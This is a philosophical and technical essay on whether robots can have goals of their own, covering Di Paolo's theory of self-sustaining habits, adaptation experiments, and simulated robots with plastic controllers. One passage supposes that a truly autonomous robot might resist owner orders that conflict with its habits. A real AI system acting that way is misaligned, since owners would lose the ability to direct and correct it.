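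Richters and Eskew also looked for an effect of everyday experience. People see blue when they look up at the sky, so a lifetime of compensating for it should make spots look yellower when the eyes turn upwards. They found no such bias, though brief training with blue above and yellow below did shift the observers' judgements. Perhaps people look up at ceilings and trees too often for the sky to have this effect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that every regularity in a person's experience becomes part of how that person sees.

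So there is fair evidence that colour vision adapts to harmless disturbances that depend on eye movements. It is harder to show that this adaptation conserves anything for the wearer's sake. A digital camera with automatic white balance also removes a yellow tint from its pictures, using a standard of white that an engineer gave it, and nobody thinks the camera has a way of life. Di Paolo therefore has to explain how a person could acquire a standard that nobody supplied.

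### How a habit keeps itself going

Di Paolo's explanation depends on plasticity, the capacity of a body or nervous system to change lastingly because of what it does. In his account, plasticity and behaviour influence each other.

1. An animal acts, and its nerves, muscles and other structures determine how it acts.
2. The activity changes some of those structures. Connections between nerve cells that are active together may grow stronger, for example.
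3. The changed structures alter what the animal does next, which changes the structures again.
4. If the animal keeps meeting similar situations, this circuit may settle into a pattern in which the behaviour maintains the very structures that produce it.
5. When something disturbs the behaviour, it also disturbs the structures, and they go on changing until the circuit settles again. Often it settles back into something like the old pattern.

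The oystercatcher's bill is a visible example, because the bird's technique for opening shells shapes the bill in a way that favours the same technique. The tip grows quickly and wears down with use. Hammering makes it blunt and thick, which helps it withstand more hammering. Stabbing keeps it thin, so it slides more easily between the halves of a shell.

A simple model shows how a preference can arise this way. Let *w* describe how well the bird's bill and nervous system suit each technique, from −1 for stabbing to +1 for hammering. The balance of what the bird does is tanh(*gw*), which also runs from −1 (always stabs) to +1 (always hammers), and *g* measures how strongly the bird's structure influences its choice. Each act pushes *w* in its own direction, and without use *w* fades back to zero. Then

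d*w*/d*t* = tanh(*gw*) − *w*.

If *g* is below 1, *w* always returns to zero, and the bird goes on using both techniques equally. If *g* is 2, zero becomes unstable and *w* settles at about +0.96 or −0.96, depending on which technique the bird used more at the start. At +0.96 it hammers about 98 percent of the time. Suppose a run of loosely closed mussels then tempts the bird to stab for a while, and *w* falls to 0.3. When ordinary mussels return, *w* climbs back to 0.96, because tanh(2 × 0.3) is about 0.54, which is greater than 0.3. The bird becomes a stabber only if *w* falls below zero.

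The equation for the bacterium's energy reserve can't explain this return. If both techniques bring in 3 units of food an hour and the bird uses 2, its reserve grows by 1 unit an hour whether *w* is +0.96 or −0.96. The bird goes back to hammering because it has hammered in the past, and Di Paolo needs a standard that is set this way rather than by survival or a designer.

The same account could apply to Kohler's goggles. Years of looking around have tuned the wearer's visual system to how colours change when the eyes move. The split lenses disrupt that match, and the system keeps changing until looking around produces the same colours as before. Disrupting the habit is enough to start the change, whereas Ashby's kitten has to burn its paw first.

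However, the equation also describes a marble in a bowl with two hollows. The marble rolls back after a nudge, but a hard enough push sends it into the other hollow. Resistance to disturbance is therefore not enough to give a system a norm. Di Paolo looks for the difference in how the pattern sustains itself.

### From a habit to an identity

A bird's habit of hammering is precarious because, when the bird stops, its bill grows back and the connections it no longer uses weaken, until the tendency to hammer has gone. The marble, by contrast, doesn't make its hollow, which will still be there if someone takes the marble away.

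The habit also seems to be operationally closed, since hammering helps keep the bill blunt, and the blunt bill helps the bird keep hammering. It still needs mussels and a living bird, much as the heart and lungs need air. Di Paolo and colleagues say that a precarious network of processes generates an identity whenever it becomes operationally closed, and that such identities can exist at many levels. This definition doesn't require the processes to be chemical.

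For Di Paolo, an organism's metabolism generates one identity, and its habits may generate others. If something can be good or bad for the metabolic identity because it supports or threatens the network that generates it, the same should hold for an identity generated by habits. A robot made of bought parts could then have something at stake, provided that its own activity had formed habits in it.

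Di Paolo concludes that a robot with goals of its own needs "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life", not a metabolism. The engineer would build a body and the rules by which its activity changes it, then let habits develop from what the robot goes through. With a built-in hunger signal or social drive, by contrast, the designer decides in advance which states count as good.

Plasticity is only part of the requirement. Di Paolo and colleagues say that a system whose identity a designer has fully specified can only follow its design, like a railway track, however plastic or lifelike it is. To avoid this, a system must build itself at some level, so that its limits come partly from its own dynamics.

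A robot with habits meets this condition to some extent. Two robots from the same factory could have different experiences, acquire different habits and resist different disturbances, and the engineer could not tell from the plans which habits each would defend. But the engineer also wrote the rules of plasticity, which limit the possible habits. In the oystercatcher model there are only two, and anyone who reads the equation can find both. A defender of the proposal has to say how much a robot's history must contribute before its habits count as something it has built.

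### Harmful habits and unwilling robots

Di Paolo draws several consequences from the idea that a habit has an identity distinct from that of the organism.

A habit can disappear while the system that had it survives. Someone who moves abroad may lose lifelong routines within a few years, such as walking to the market or eating dinner at a certain hour, and stay healthy. A robot could likewise have something at stake even if no failure would destroy it. Recharging a flat battery would not restore a habit that had faded from disuse. But if the habit consisted of numbers in a computer's memory, a backup copy might restore it, and its loss would then be no more permanent than a flat battery.

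Habits can also harm the system that has them, as addiction does. Each cigarette helps to maintain the brain changes and daily routines that make the next one likely, so smoking sustains itself while it damages the smoker. The metabolic view has trouble with such cases, as it did with the rats that chose brain stimulation over food. For Di Paolo, they are to be expected if daughter-values can come to conflict with the mother-value. But this conflict also makes it harder to say whose good a habit serves. Smoking less is bad for the habit but good for the smoker, and we can't tell which of the two identities the person should side with just from the fact that both exist.

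It also follows that a robot without plasticity has nothing to conserve. If someone uncrosses the wires of Braitenberg's vehicle, nothing in it works to restore the old behaviour. The vehicle moves in a regular way, but its movements did not make the wiring and do not maintain it.

Finally, a truly autonomous robot might have to be persuaded to work. If it had a way of life of its own, an order that conflicted with its habits would disturb it, and it might resist. Its owner couldn't simply program it, and would have to train it as a shepherd trains a dog, by building on what it is already inclined to do. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly object to theories in which an agent only responds to stimuli or satisfies internal demands, because in both cases the agent merely obeys. The possibility of resistance is a serious drawback for manufacturers, and it may explain why few engineers have tried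 to build such robots.

Reluctance alone would be weak evidence that a robot is autonomous, since a washing machine with a jammed door also fails to follow instructions. It would be better evidence if the robot found new ways to keep up its old routine when someone blocked the usual way, and if its owner could change the routine only by giving it the chance to form another.

### What would weed out a robot's bad habits

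Most patterns that could sustain themselves would be useless or dangerous to an animal. In Di Paolo's account, the need to survive eliminates the ones that are not viable, because an animal whose habits keep it from eating will die, and its habits will end too. This fits his claim that survival leaves many ways of living open, since the need to survive rules some out without determining which of the rest an animal adopts.

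The oystercatcher model shows why this filter matters. Suppose the mussels grow thicker shells, so that hammering yields only 1 unit of food an hour while stabbing still yields 3. The equation for *w* doesn't include food, so a bird that followed it would keep hammering 98 percent of the time. It would lose nearly 1 unit an hour, and a reserve of 100 units would last about 104 hours. Its habit would stay strong until it starved. A real bird would get hungry, become restless and probably try something else, because its needs influence its habits long before it is close to death.

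A robot that draws its power from a wall socket has no such needs. It might drive into a corner, push against the wall and strengthen the connections that make it push, until pushing became a self-sustaining pattern. If it then resisted efforts to move it, it would have a way of life according to the argument so far, although most people would say it was stuck.

An engineer could add a filter, for instance by making the robot's connections change at random whenever its motors overheat or its battery runs low. This would be Ashby's second feedback loop, and it would probably get the robot out of the corner. The robot would acquire its own habits, but the limits the engineer chose would determine which ones it kept. The standard for good and bad habits would therefore be extrinsic, as it was in the homeostat.

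The robot's surroundings also provide some selection, because a habit can last only if the situations that support it keep recurring. A robot that people constantly pick up and move would not keep pushing against one wall for long. But this selection favours whatever habit happens to persist in a given place, including pushing against the wall in a room that nobody enters.

A more promising possibility is that habits could select one another. A bird's hammering depends on its habits of walking to the mussel bed and searching it, so a habit that kept the bird away from the shore would undermine the hammering too. Later researchers developed this idea into a theory of habit networks. It gives a robot a standard that doesn't depend on staying alive, because a habit can be bad for the rest of the robot's way of life. But habits can support one another while ruining the body, as a heavy drinker's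 routines often do. A robot without needs lacks the further standard, survival, by which such a way of life is bad for an animal.

Di Paolo therefore can't leave the filter to engineers as a practical detail. In an animal, the filter ties the daughter-values to a being for which things are already good or bad. A robot without needs would have daughter-values but no mother-value, and the examples of animals and people can't show whether that is possible.

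### The wearers were alive throughout

Di Paolo's use of Kohler's experiment has a similar problem. The experiment seems to show that people can adapt to a disturbance that doesn't threaten their survival. Di Paolo needs the further conclusion that a norm of this kind could exist in something that has no survival to threaten. But everyone who wore the goggles was alive, so the experiment can't show what would happen without metabolism.

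A person can care about winning a game of chess when nothing in his life depends on it, and no one could derive the rules of chess from the need for food. But this doesn't show that something that has never been alive could care about winning. Staying alive might be necessary for anything to matter to a person, even if it determines very little of what does.

Supporters of the metabolic view can therefore accept the experiment. They can argue that a living body gives the wearer a perspective from which things matter, and that habits then supply the details. They can add that the nerve cells that adapted to the goggles were alive and used oxygen and glucose to maintain their connections. But the experiment does count against the stronger claim that every norm an organism follows gets its content from survival. Di Paolo and colleagues had already rejected that claim when they disagreed with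 Weber over smoking.

The experiment also doesn't show that metabolism is required. Habits might get their importance from the living body, or they might be important in their own right wherever they occur. Living subjects have both habits and a metabolism, so telling these possibilities apart would require habits in something that doesn't metabolise. A robot could have such habits, but an observer would still have to decide whether keeping them up mattered to the robot, which was the original question.

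Di Paolo doesn't claim to have settled this, and he acknowledges that a better theory of habits is "badly needed". As the examples show, such a theory would have to, among other things, distinguish a habit from the repeated movements of a robot stuck in a corner. It would have to say how much a habit must contribute to its own persistence, and where one habit ends and the next begins. It would also have to explain how the habits of a single body combine into one way of life. Otherwise, a robot with ten habits might have ten small identities and no goals of its own.

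## Simulated robots that form and defend habits

In 2000 Di Paolo built a simulated robot that faced much the same kind of disturbance as the people who wore Kohler's goggles, and in 2003 he first set out his argument about habits. Since then, he and others have simulated robots that come to prefer one lamp to another, or that settle into routines nobody planned. These robots are computer programs that calculate, moment by moment, how a body moves, what its sensors receive and how its controller responds. Unlike the goggles experiment, they can show whether a pattern of behaviour keeps itself going in something that doesn't metabolise.

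### Recovering from swapped sensors

Di Paolo's 2000 robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a controller of eight artificial neurons. Lamps appeared one at a time, and the robot had to drive to each one. Artificial evolution selected controllers that both approached the lamps and kept the neurons' firing rates within certain bounds. Iizuka and Di Paolo explain in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (2007) that a neuron's connections keep their strengths while it fires within its bounds. When it goes outside them, plasticity switches on and the connections change until the firing rate returns. This is Ashby's ultrastability with firing rates as the essential variables.

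Once a robot had evolved, Di Paolo swapped its left and right sensors, which has the same effect as uncrossing the wires of Braitenberg's vehicle. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a 2010 conference paper, traces the test to an experiment that the psychologist James Taylor published in 1962, in which a person adapted to this kind of disturbance. Unlike Braitenberg's vehicle, Di Paolo's robot can recover.

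1. With its sensors in their usual places, the robot approaches the lamps, its neurons fire within bounds and its connections don't change.
2. After the swap, a lamp on the left excites the sensor that used to be on the right, and the robot turns the wrong way. Its neurons now receive unfamiliar input, and some of them leave their bounds.
3. The connections to those neurons start to change. This alters how the robot moves, and therefore what it senses.
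4. The changes stop when the neurons are back within bounds. If evolution has linked this internal stability to approaching lamps, the robot is by then driving towards them again.

The robots had never experienced swapped sensors while they were evolving, so they could not have inherited a special routine for handling them. The robot recovered in only about half of the runs that stayed stable over the long term.

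Di Paolo admits that internal stability and light-seeking don't have to go together, which is why the last step contains an "if". Evolution rewarded both, but a robot could achieve one without the other. If its neurons stay within bounds whatever its sensors receive, plasticity will never switch on, and after the swap the robot will drive away from every lamp. Another robot might begin to change its connections, but the changes would stop if it reached a stable state while circling in the dark. An observer who expects light-seeking would say that both robots had failed, but both would meet the only standard built into their controllers, which is that neurons stay within bounds.

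The comparison with Kohler's goggles is therefore weaker than it looks. A robot that recovers restores an old way of behaving without any threat to its survival. But its plasticity restores a set of firing rates, and the light-seeking returns with them only if evolution happened to link the two. The robot's own past behaviour didn't create that link, whereas the people who wore the goggles had formed their habits through years of looking around.

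### A battery that runs down

Di Paolo also simulated a robot with a battery, which makes losing the lamps costly even for a robot whose neurons remain stable. The variable *E* stands for the battery's charge and follows the equation

τ d*E*/d*t* = −*E* + 10(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/2.

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the readings of the two light sensors, each at most 10, and τ is 2,500 time units. When *E* leaves its bounds, the controller starts changing at random. An engineer might use this filter to get a robot out of a corner.

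In the dark, both sensor readings are zero, and a battery that starts at 10 follows *E* = 10e^(−*t*/2500). It falls to 2 after 2,500 × ln 5, or about 4,024 time units, which is as long as 40 lamp presentations. Charging is much faster. With both sensors at their maximum, *E* climbs towards 100 and goes from 0 to 10 in 2,500 × ln(10/9), or about 263 time units. A robot that spent three presentations right beside a lamp could therefore do without light for several dozen more presentations.

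The robot's need to charge its battery thus leaves much of its behaviour open, just as an oystercatcher's need for food doesn't determine whether it hammers or stabs. The robot can approach lamps in a straight line or in loops, and it can ignore most of them.

Di Paolo ran the robot through 20,000 lamps and swapped its sensors halfway through. Because the battery drains slowly, a robot that turns away from a few lamps after the swap still has charge left, so its neurons have time to adjust before the random changes begin. If the neurons settle into a stable state in which the robot avoids lamps, the battery keeps draining, and the random changes then disturb that state. The 10,000 lamps after the swap last about 250 times as long as the battery takes to fall from 10 to 2, which leaves plenty of time for a blind search.

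However, Di Paolo chose the battery, the rate at which it drains and the bounds on its charge. The equation doesn't include the motors, so the robot loses charge as fast when parked as when moving at speed. If he had made darkness charge the battery, the same random changes would have tended to produce a robot that avoided lamps. Keeping *E* within bounds is therefore an extrinsic goal, though he didn't decide exactly how the robot would achieve it.

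### An agent that gives itself instructions

The battery gives the robot one constant need, whereas animals pursue different goals at different times. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) built an agent with a component that picks among several goals, as a warning against this design.

The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. Its neural network, produced by artificial evolution, makes it catch circles and avoid diamonds when an external signal is 0, and do the opposite when the signal is 1. The best agents succeeded at either task more than 85 percent of the time.

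At this stage an experimenter still set the signal. The researchers then connected the signal to a pair of neurons that oscillate while nothing is in view. When a shape appears, the pair settles at a high or low output, depending on where it was in its cycle, and that output becomes the signal. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, and someone watching might call it capricious.

In a loose sense this agent sets its own goals. Its choice depends on when and where the shape appears, not only on the shape itself or an internal clock. Di Paolo and Iizuka still reject it as a model of autonomy. They point out that the pair of neurons could be in another room and send its output by remote control. The pair has taken over the experimenter's job, but the rest of the agent still follows instructions. In their view, spreading that component across the whole network would not help, because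 autonomy is a property of how a system is organised rather than a function it performs.

The remote-control argument, taken alone, rules out too much. If surgeons kept the part of someone's brain that regulates hunger in another room, linked to the rest by radio, the hunger would still be that person's. A better reason for rejecting the agent is that its two components do nothing to keep each other going. If the researchers disconnected the oscillating neurons, the other network would go on catching shapes under a fixed signal, and the oscillation would continue too. A mammal's heart and lungs, by contrast, soon fail without each other, wherever they are located.

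### A preference for one of two lamps

Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted a robot whose choices came from its whole controller. They define a preference as the commitment with which an agent carries out a choice, and they measure it by how well the choice withstands disturbance. Counting choices would not be enough, since a robot might keep going to the same lamp only because that lamp was always nearer. The word "Spinozist" in their title refers to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives, as far as it can, to remain what it is.

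Their robot has ten neurons and separate pairs of sensors for two kinds of lamp, A and B. Four neurons receive input from the sensors, two drive the wheels, and the other four are internal. An internal neuron's incoming connections stay the same when its firing rate is in one of two ranges, 0.15 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. For half of the internal neurons, the researchers assigned the upper range to approaching lamp A and the lower range to approaching lamp B. They did the reverse for the other half.

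Outside these ranges, the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes by

Δ*w* = *η* *z*ᵢ *p*(*z*ⱼ)

per unit of time. Here *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the firing rates of the two neurons, *η* is a learning rate set by evolution, and *p* depends on where *z*ⱼ lies. If an internal neuron fires at 0.45, *p* is negative, so its incoming connections decrease and its firing tends to drop back to 0.4. If it fires at 0.55, *p* is positive and its firing tends to rise to 0.6. Either way, the controller ends up in a state that supports one of the two behaviours.

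In Iizuka and Di Paolo's robot, experience also alters the connections that determine where the activity settles, as if a marble's rolling could reshape the bowl it rolls in. They wanted this because a marble in a fixed bowl with two hollows changes hollows only when something knocks it hard enough, and a robot that switched lamps only after a random jolt would not have changed its preference in any interesting sense.

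Artificial evolution had to link each lamp to its firing range. The score for a trial was (*F*_D + *F*_P) × *F*_H. *F*_D measures how much of the distance to the correct lamp the robot covered, *F*_P is the share of the trial it spent near that lamp, and *F*_H rewards neurons for firing in the lamp's range. A robot that ends up at the correct lamp and spends 60 percent of the trial near it scores 1.6 if *F*_H is 1 and 0.8 if *F*_H is 0.5. In trials with two lamps, the one the robot had to ignore blinked.

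Light-seeking evolved easily, but robots that linked the two behaviours to the two ranges were hard to obtain, and Iizuka and Di Paolo studied a single successful one. They presented 100 pairs of lamps in a row with both lamps shining steadily, a situation the robot had not met during its evolution. It always went to one lamp or the other. It chose B for about the first 25 pairs, then A for about 35, and switched only four times in the whole series.

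The researchers then tried to draw the robot away from the lamp it favoured. At the 50th pair, when it was heading for A and needed about 750 time steps to get there, they swapped the lamps. If they did this early in the approach, the robot turned and went to A in its new place, but if they waited until about 350 steps had passed, lamp B was so close and bright that the robot stayed with it.

In another version, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed lamp A and put B in its place. When they made the swap early, the robot did not carry on towards B, even though B was now the only lamp there and the robot had been selected for approaching any single lamp. They regard this as very strong evidence that something inside the robot sustains the preference. It certainly rules out the explanation that the robot just drives to whatever light it can see.

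The strength of the preference varied. The researchers measured it by restarting the robot from its state at several points in the series, with the lamps at many angles. From its state at the 20th pair, the robot went to B almost wherever the lamps were, and from its state at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. From its states at the 25th and 95th pairs, its choice depended on the lamps' positions. Di Paolo and Iizuka compare this to people alternating between concentrating on a task and being open to distraction. They note that most evolved robots never become open to distraction and hover around their targets.

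A preference could also change less often when the surroundings varied less. The series with four changes had more than usual. Over 100 runs, the robot averaged 1.16 changes per 100 pairs, counting only preferences that lasted more than three visits. The average fell to 0.25 when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to the robot, and to 0.039 when the lamps never moved. So the surroundings helped to cause the changes, but they were not the only cause.

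The mechanism may also help explain some human behaviour. Infants between about 7 and 12 months old often look for a toy where they found it before, even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. Rachel Wood and Di Paolo used the same arrangement of two stable ranges to reproduce this error and its disappearance as children get older. Their result suggests that this kind of persistence doesn't require an explicit belief about where the toy is.

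### What the preference robot lacks

The preference is robust but not precarious. When the researchers switched plasticity off at the 20th or the 50th pair, the robot kept the preference it had at that moment for the rest of the test. In those runs, plasticity helped the robot change its preference but was not needed to maintain it. The robot's connections last without use, unlike the oystercatcher's blunt bill, so the robot's preference falls short of a habit in Di Paolo's sense.

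Iizuka and Di Paolo note that they imposed the two ranges themselves, so the robot switches "between a choice of externally-provided goals" and creates none of its own. They suggest that a better robot would develop its stable ranges through its own activity.

Artificial evolution also depends on designers' choices. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey in which a robot had to find a goal it couldn't see from a distance. A lamp stood beside the goal in half of the trials and far from it in the others, so a robot could learn from its first attempt whether to go towards the lamp or away from it. When the researchers rewarded only success, evolution produced robots that ignored the lamp, always used the same strategy and found the goal half of the time. To evolve robots that learned to use the lamp, the researchers had to intervene further, by giving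 early generations extra credit for approaching the lamp.

This need not count against the preference robot, since herding matters to a sheepdog even though people bred it to herd. But breeders started with an animal for which some things were already good or bad. Light matters to the preference robot's controller only because the evolutionary score linked it to certain firing rates. Di Paolo and Iizuka contrast this link with the much closer connection between an animal's metabolism and its search for food.

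### Habits like paths in the grass

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) simulated habits that fade without use. They compare a habit to a path across a field. People walking over the grass wear it down, and the bare strip attracts more walkers. If people stop using the path, the grass grows back.

The grass corresponds to a controller that Egbert and Barandiaran call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. "Deformable" means that the robot's activity changes the medium, and "iterant" means that these changes make the robot more likely to repeat that activity. The medium has no artificial neurons and no reward signal, unlike many earlier models of habit, in which a separate component selects which actions to strengthen.

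The robot leaves its paths in a space of sensory and motor states, not on the floor. If it has two motors and two sensors, four numbers describe its state, and its activity traces a line through a four-dimensional space. The medium stores this line as a series of points called nodes. Each node records a state *p*, the direction and speed *v* at which the state was changing there, and a weight *w*.

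1. When the robot is in an unfamiliar state, with few nodes nearby, its motors change at random.
2. As it moves through such states, the medium records new nodes. A node starts to influence the motors one time unit later.
3. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes take over from the random activity. They make the motors change as they did before, and they pull the state back towards the old path if it has strayed to one side. Distant nodes have very little effect.
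4. Nodes near the robot's current state gain weight, while the others lose it. A node whose weight falls to zero no longer affects the robot.

The change in a node's weight is

d*w*/d*t* = −*a* + *b* *d*(*p*, *x*),

where *x* is the robot's current state. The function *d* measures closeness: it is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node and approaches 0 far away. The constants *a* and *b* set the speeds of decay and reinforcement. Over a long period, a node can survive only if its average closeness to the robot's state is at least *a*/*b*. If *b* were ten times *a*, for example, the robot would have to spend the equivalent of a tenth of its time right at the node.

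The robot returns to a node only if all the nodes along a path together lead it back there, given how its movements change what it senses. The patterns that last are therefore the ones that form loops. This is much closer to operational closure than anything in the preference robot, because the nodes produce the behaviour that preserves them.

In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), the medium controlled two kinds of robot in a small square arena. A source of light and sound moved around the arena in a circle, pausing once per lap. One kind of robot had two eyes, which responded most strongly when they were near the light and facing it. The other had two ears, which responded to how fast they were approaching the sound or moving away from it, much as a siren's pitch changes as it passes.

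Nobody gave the robots a task. The researchers ran ten robots of each kind and examined one of each closely. They found seven repeated patterns in the robot with eyes. In one, it drove in loops with squarish corners and avoided the light, and in another it followed the light around. One pattern formed at about time 250, disappeared, and came back about 1,000 time units later. Its nodes had gained enough weight to last through the gap, and the robot then strengthened them again.

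The senses also influenced which habits could form, even though the medium contained no description of the robot's body. Both robots habitually circled the moving source, but through quite different sequences of sensing and moving. Among 50 robots with eyes and 50 with ears, motor activity was more alike within each group than between them. Random motor activity would not have produced this difference.

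The evidence for a rich set of habits is limited. The researchers featured two robots because they showed a wide variety of habits and returned to old ones. Some of the others quickly settled into one pattern and kept it for the whole run, which is hard to tell apart from being stuck. The researchers identified the patterns by eye. They could see which patterns recurred, but they did not push the robots off course to test which patterns the robots would defend. The preference robot had passed tests of that sort, but its preference was not precarious.

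Egbert and Barandiaran's original study covered robots in one and two dimensions, and showed that habits could form spontaneously or be imprinted by a trainer. Gillard, Fix and Dutech (2022), in *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, published a replication study with their code. Woolford (2023) developed three more models of self-maintaining habits in a doctoral thesis and used them to control simulated robots.

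### What happens when a habit is about to fade

According to *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, robots like these have problems of their own, in a basic sense. A self-driving car that takes someone to dinner solves the passenger's problem, but a habit in the medium has to keep recurring or it will disappear, whether or not that helps anyone.

The argument has some merit. No engineer programmed the square loops, and they serve no purpose of the researchers. The habits also avoid the objection that undermined Parisi's hunger input, because the medium has no signal for good and bad that a programmer could reverse. If someone reversed the sign of *b*, the robot would wear away its paths as it used them and form no lasting habits, rather than come to value the opposite things.

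Like the robot's habit, a path in the grass lasts only while people keep using it, and its presence makes them more likely to do so. But when a university closes for the summer and the grass grows back, nobody thinks that the path had a problem it failed to solve. The robot does differ from the path, because its movements come from the nodes themselves, whereas walkers have their own reasons for crossing the field. The robot's pattern therefore produces itself more completely, but that doesn't explain why the pattern's survival should matter.

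Di Paolo's own notion of adaptivity is a stricter test, because the robot would have to act before a habit reached the limit of its viability. In the medium, a habit reaches that limit when its nodes run out of weight. In the 2022 version, a node with almost no weight influences the motors as much as one with a large weight. In earlier versions, a node's influence depended more gradually on its weight, but nodes did not gain influence as they faded. So the robot does nothing special to save a habit that is about to disappear.

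A swimming bacterium doesn't measure its energy reserve either, although its responses usually keep the reserve up. Similarly, the medium usually keeps a path's nodes alive by correcting small departures from the path. A separate 2018 paper by Egbert examines how far such systems count as adaptive. The comparison with the bacterium seems fair for small disturbances, but it fails once the robot has taken up another routine. The nodes of the old habit are then too far away to have much effect, and the robot will return to them only if its other activity happens to lead there. A bacterium in a place without sugar, by contrast, keeps swimming and tumbling, which gives it a chance of finding some.

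A programmer could fill this gap with a rule that made fading nodes pull harder and from further away. The robot would then return to routines it had neglected, and observers might say it missed those routines. This would be a better model of a habit that defends itself, but the rule would fully explain the robot's return whether or not anything mattered to the robot. More experiments on how strongly robots resist disturbance would face the same problem, because they measure only what a robot does to keep a pattern going.

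Iizuka and Di Paolo write that preference in natural agents involves a capacity to appreciate the value of a choice, and that their model lacks this capacity. They suggest that some future account of how systems generate value might supply it. Given Di Paolo's proposal, one might expect that account to begin with habits that form and maintain themselves, as the medium's do. But Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether a system that does not physically build itself can have an identity at this level.

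## The objection that a self-producing agent is still required

A robot that keeps up a habit still has a body that someone else built, and that body lasts whether or not the robot does anything. Froese and Ziemke consider this a serious obstacle to the robot having goals of its own. They argue that behaviour means something to a system only if the system also produces itself, so an engineer who copies an organism's behaviour without its self-production does not reproduce what the behaviour means to the organism.

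Those who raise this objection call the missing property constitutive autonomy. A system has it if it produces its own identity through operational closure under precarious conditions. A living cell is the standard example, but the definition doesn't mention chemistry. Varela proposed the more general idea in the late 1970s, when other researchers were applying "autopoiesis" loosely to things like social institutions. He wanted a term that could also cover the nervous and immune systems.

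In this account, a system needs constitutive autonomy to have intrinsic goals, and it also needs adaptivity for sense-making. Froese and Ziemke don't claim that the two properties together are enough for agency. They use an imaginary robot to argue that engineers can't start with adaptivity, which looks much easier to build, and leave self-production for later.

### A robot on a table

The robot comes from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who argued in 2004 that cognition doesn't require autopoiesis. For them, a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", a term they deliberately leave vague. Their robot drives around on a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. If it detects the edge and turns away in time, it counts as cognitive, even though none of its parts produces any other.

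Froese and Ziemke add a further condition, that the robot must stay on one side of the table, say the left half. Under Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot is cognitive as long as it happens to stay there and stops being cognitive once it crosses the middle, even though its sensors, motors and program have not changed. Only the experimenter has any reason to care which side it is on. Writing the rule into the robot's program would not change this, because the robot would then turn back at the middle for the experimenter's reasons.

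The left-half rule is more arbitrary than the rule about the edge, because crossing the middle doesn't harm the robot, while falling onto a stone floor may break it. Bourgine and Stewart could therefore count only conditions that a system must meet to survive. That would exclude the left-half rule, but also their own rule against stopping, since a parked robot is safe. But a vase also breaks if it falls off a table, and nobody thinks the vase has a goal of staying on the table. Unlike the vase, the robot does turn away from the edge. However, it doesn't need to do so in order to exist, since it would be safer switched off in the middle of the table. It has to avoid the edge only because somebody wants it to keep moving.

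Froese and Ziemke also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action, which covers any interaction that changes the system's relation to its surroundings. If a draught rolls the robot across the table, that relation changes just as it does when the motors run, so we can't use the definition to tell whether the robot or the draught acted. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* describes a similar problem with a definition of embodiment that requires only a system and an environment that can affect each other. Under that definition, a granite outcrop in the Antarctic is embodied, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the wind's flow.

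One could distinguish the motors from the draught by where the energy comes from, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did. But Froese and Ziemke also want to know what makes the robot, rather than the robot and its table together, the thing that acts. A cell separates itself from its surroundings by producing its own membrane and chemistry, while an observer has to decide where the robot ends.

Di Paolo's proposal suggests another way the left half of the table could become important. Suppose the robot has a plastic controller and, after driving around for a long time, settles into circling a lamp on the left. The connections that produce the circling last only while the robot keeps doing it. If someone shuts the robot in the right half for long enough, the pattern disappears. Being on the left now supports a pattern that the robot's own activity maintains, even though nobody told it to stay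 there. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether the pattern amounts to an identity or is just something that happens to a machine that would exist anyway.

### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turn their requirements into two principles for engineers: a system must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with the environment in relation to a viability constraint.

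The principle about regulation does not specify where the constraint comes from. If a designer supplies it, as Ashby did for the homeostat, researchers can study regulation separately from self-production. But if it has to come from the system's own identity, an engineer must satisfy both principles at once.

They call the principle about identity the hard problem of their approach, because it seems to rule out the two usual ways of making an autonomous robot. The more obvious way is for an engineer to design the robot directly, make the parts and put them together, so that it is complete before it does anything. Ziemke quotes the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who observed that a watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs before assembling them, whereas a newt grows from a single cell that develops into new organs.

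Artificial evolution gives the designer less control over the details, but someone must still decide in advance what counts as an individual, because the process needs individuals to score, discard and copy. In Di Paolo's experiments with light-seeking robots, the settings of the neural network evolved, but he had already decided that each robot would have eight neurons and two wheels. Froese and Ziemke add that natural selection also requires organisms that already exist and reproduce.

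They conclude that engineers should create conditions in which an agent forms itself, and then hope it behaves as they want. They even say that the designer should have no direct influence on the agent. This seems stronger than their argument requires, since a bacterium that chemists built from scratch would then have to maintain itself. The principle is better understood as a claim about how a system persists. Direct design may still be hopeless in practice, since even the simplest cell is extremely complicated.

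### Evolving the conditions instead of the agent

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, suggest a way to keep using artificial evolution. The algorithm would select the properties of a medium in which an autonomous system might form, rather than select agents, and researchers would then check whether one had formed. A conference rejected the paper, and the paper's model falls short of the goal, but the paper shows in some detail what success would require.

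The model has two identical components that move along an endless line. They face in opposite directions, so left for one is right for the other. Each has three artificial neurons and a sensor that is on when their centres are less than 20 units apart. The sensor doesn't detect the other component's speed or direction. The algorithm favoured pairs that came into contact as far as possible from where they had started. A rule such as "always go left" would fail because the two would move apart.

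In the successful pairs, the two components found each other and then travelled together, swaying back and forth. When contact breaks, one component's neurons move towards a state in which it slows down, which brings the two back together. Contact then moves the neurons towards another state, in which the component speeds up again. The swaying continues because the contact always changes before the neurons settle into either state.

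To find out whether both components contributed to the joint movement, Froese and Di Paolo recorded one component's movements during a successful run. They then restarted the run with the recording in place of that component. The other component made brief contact with the recording, passed it and moved away in the opposite direction. The joint movement therefore depends on each component responding to the other.

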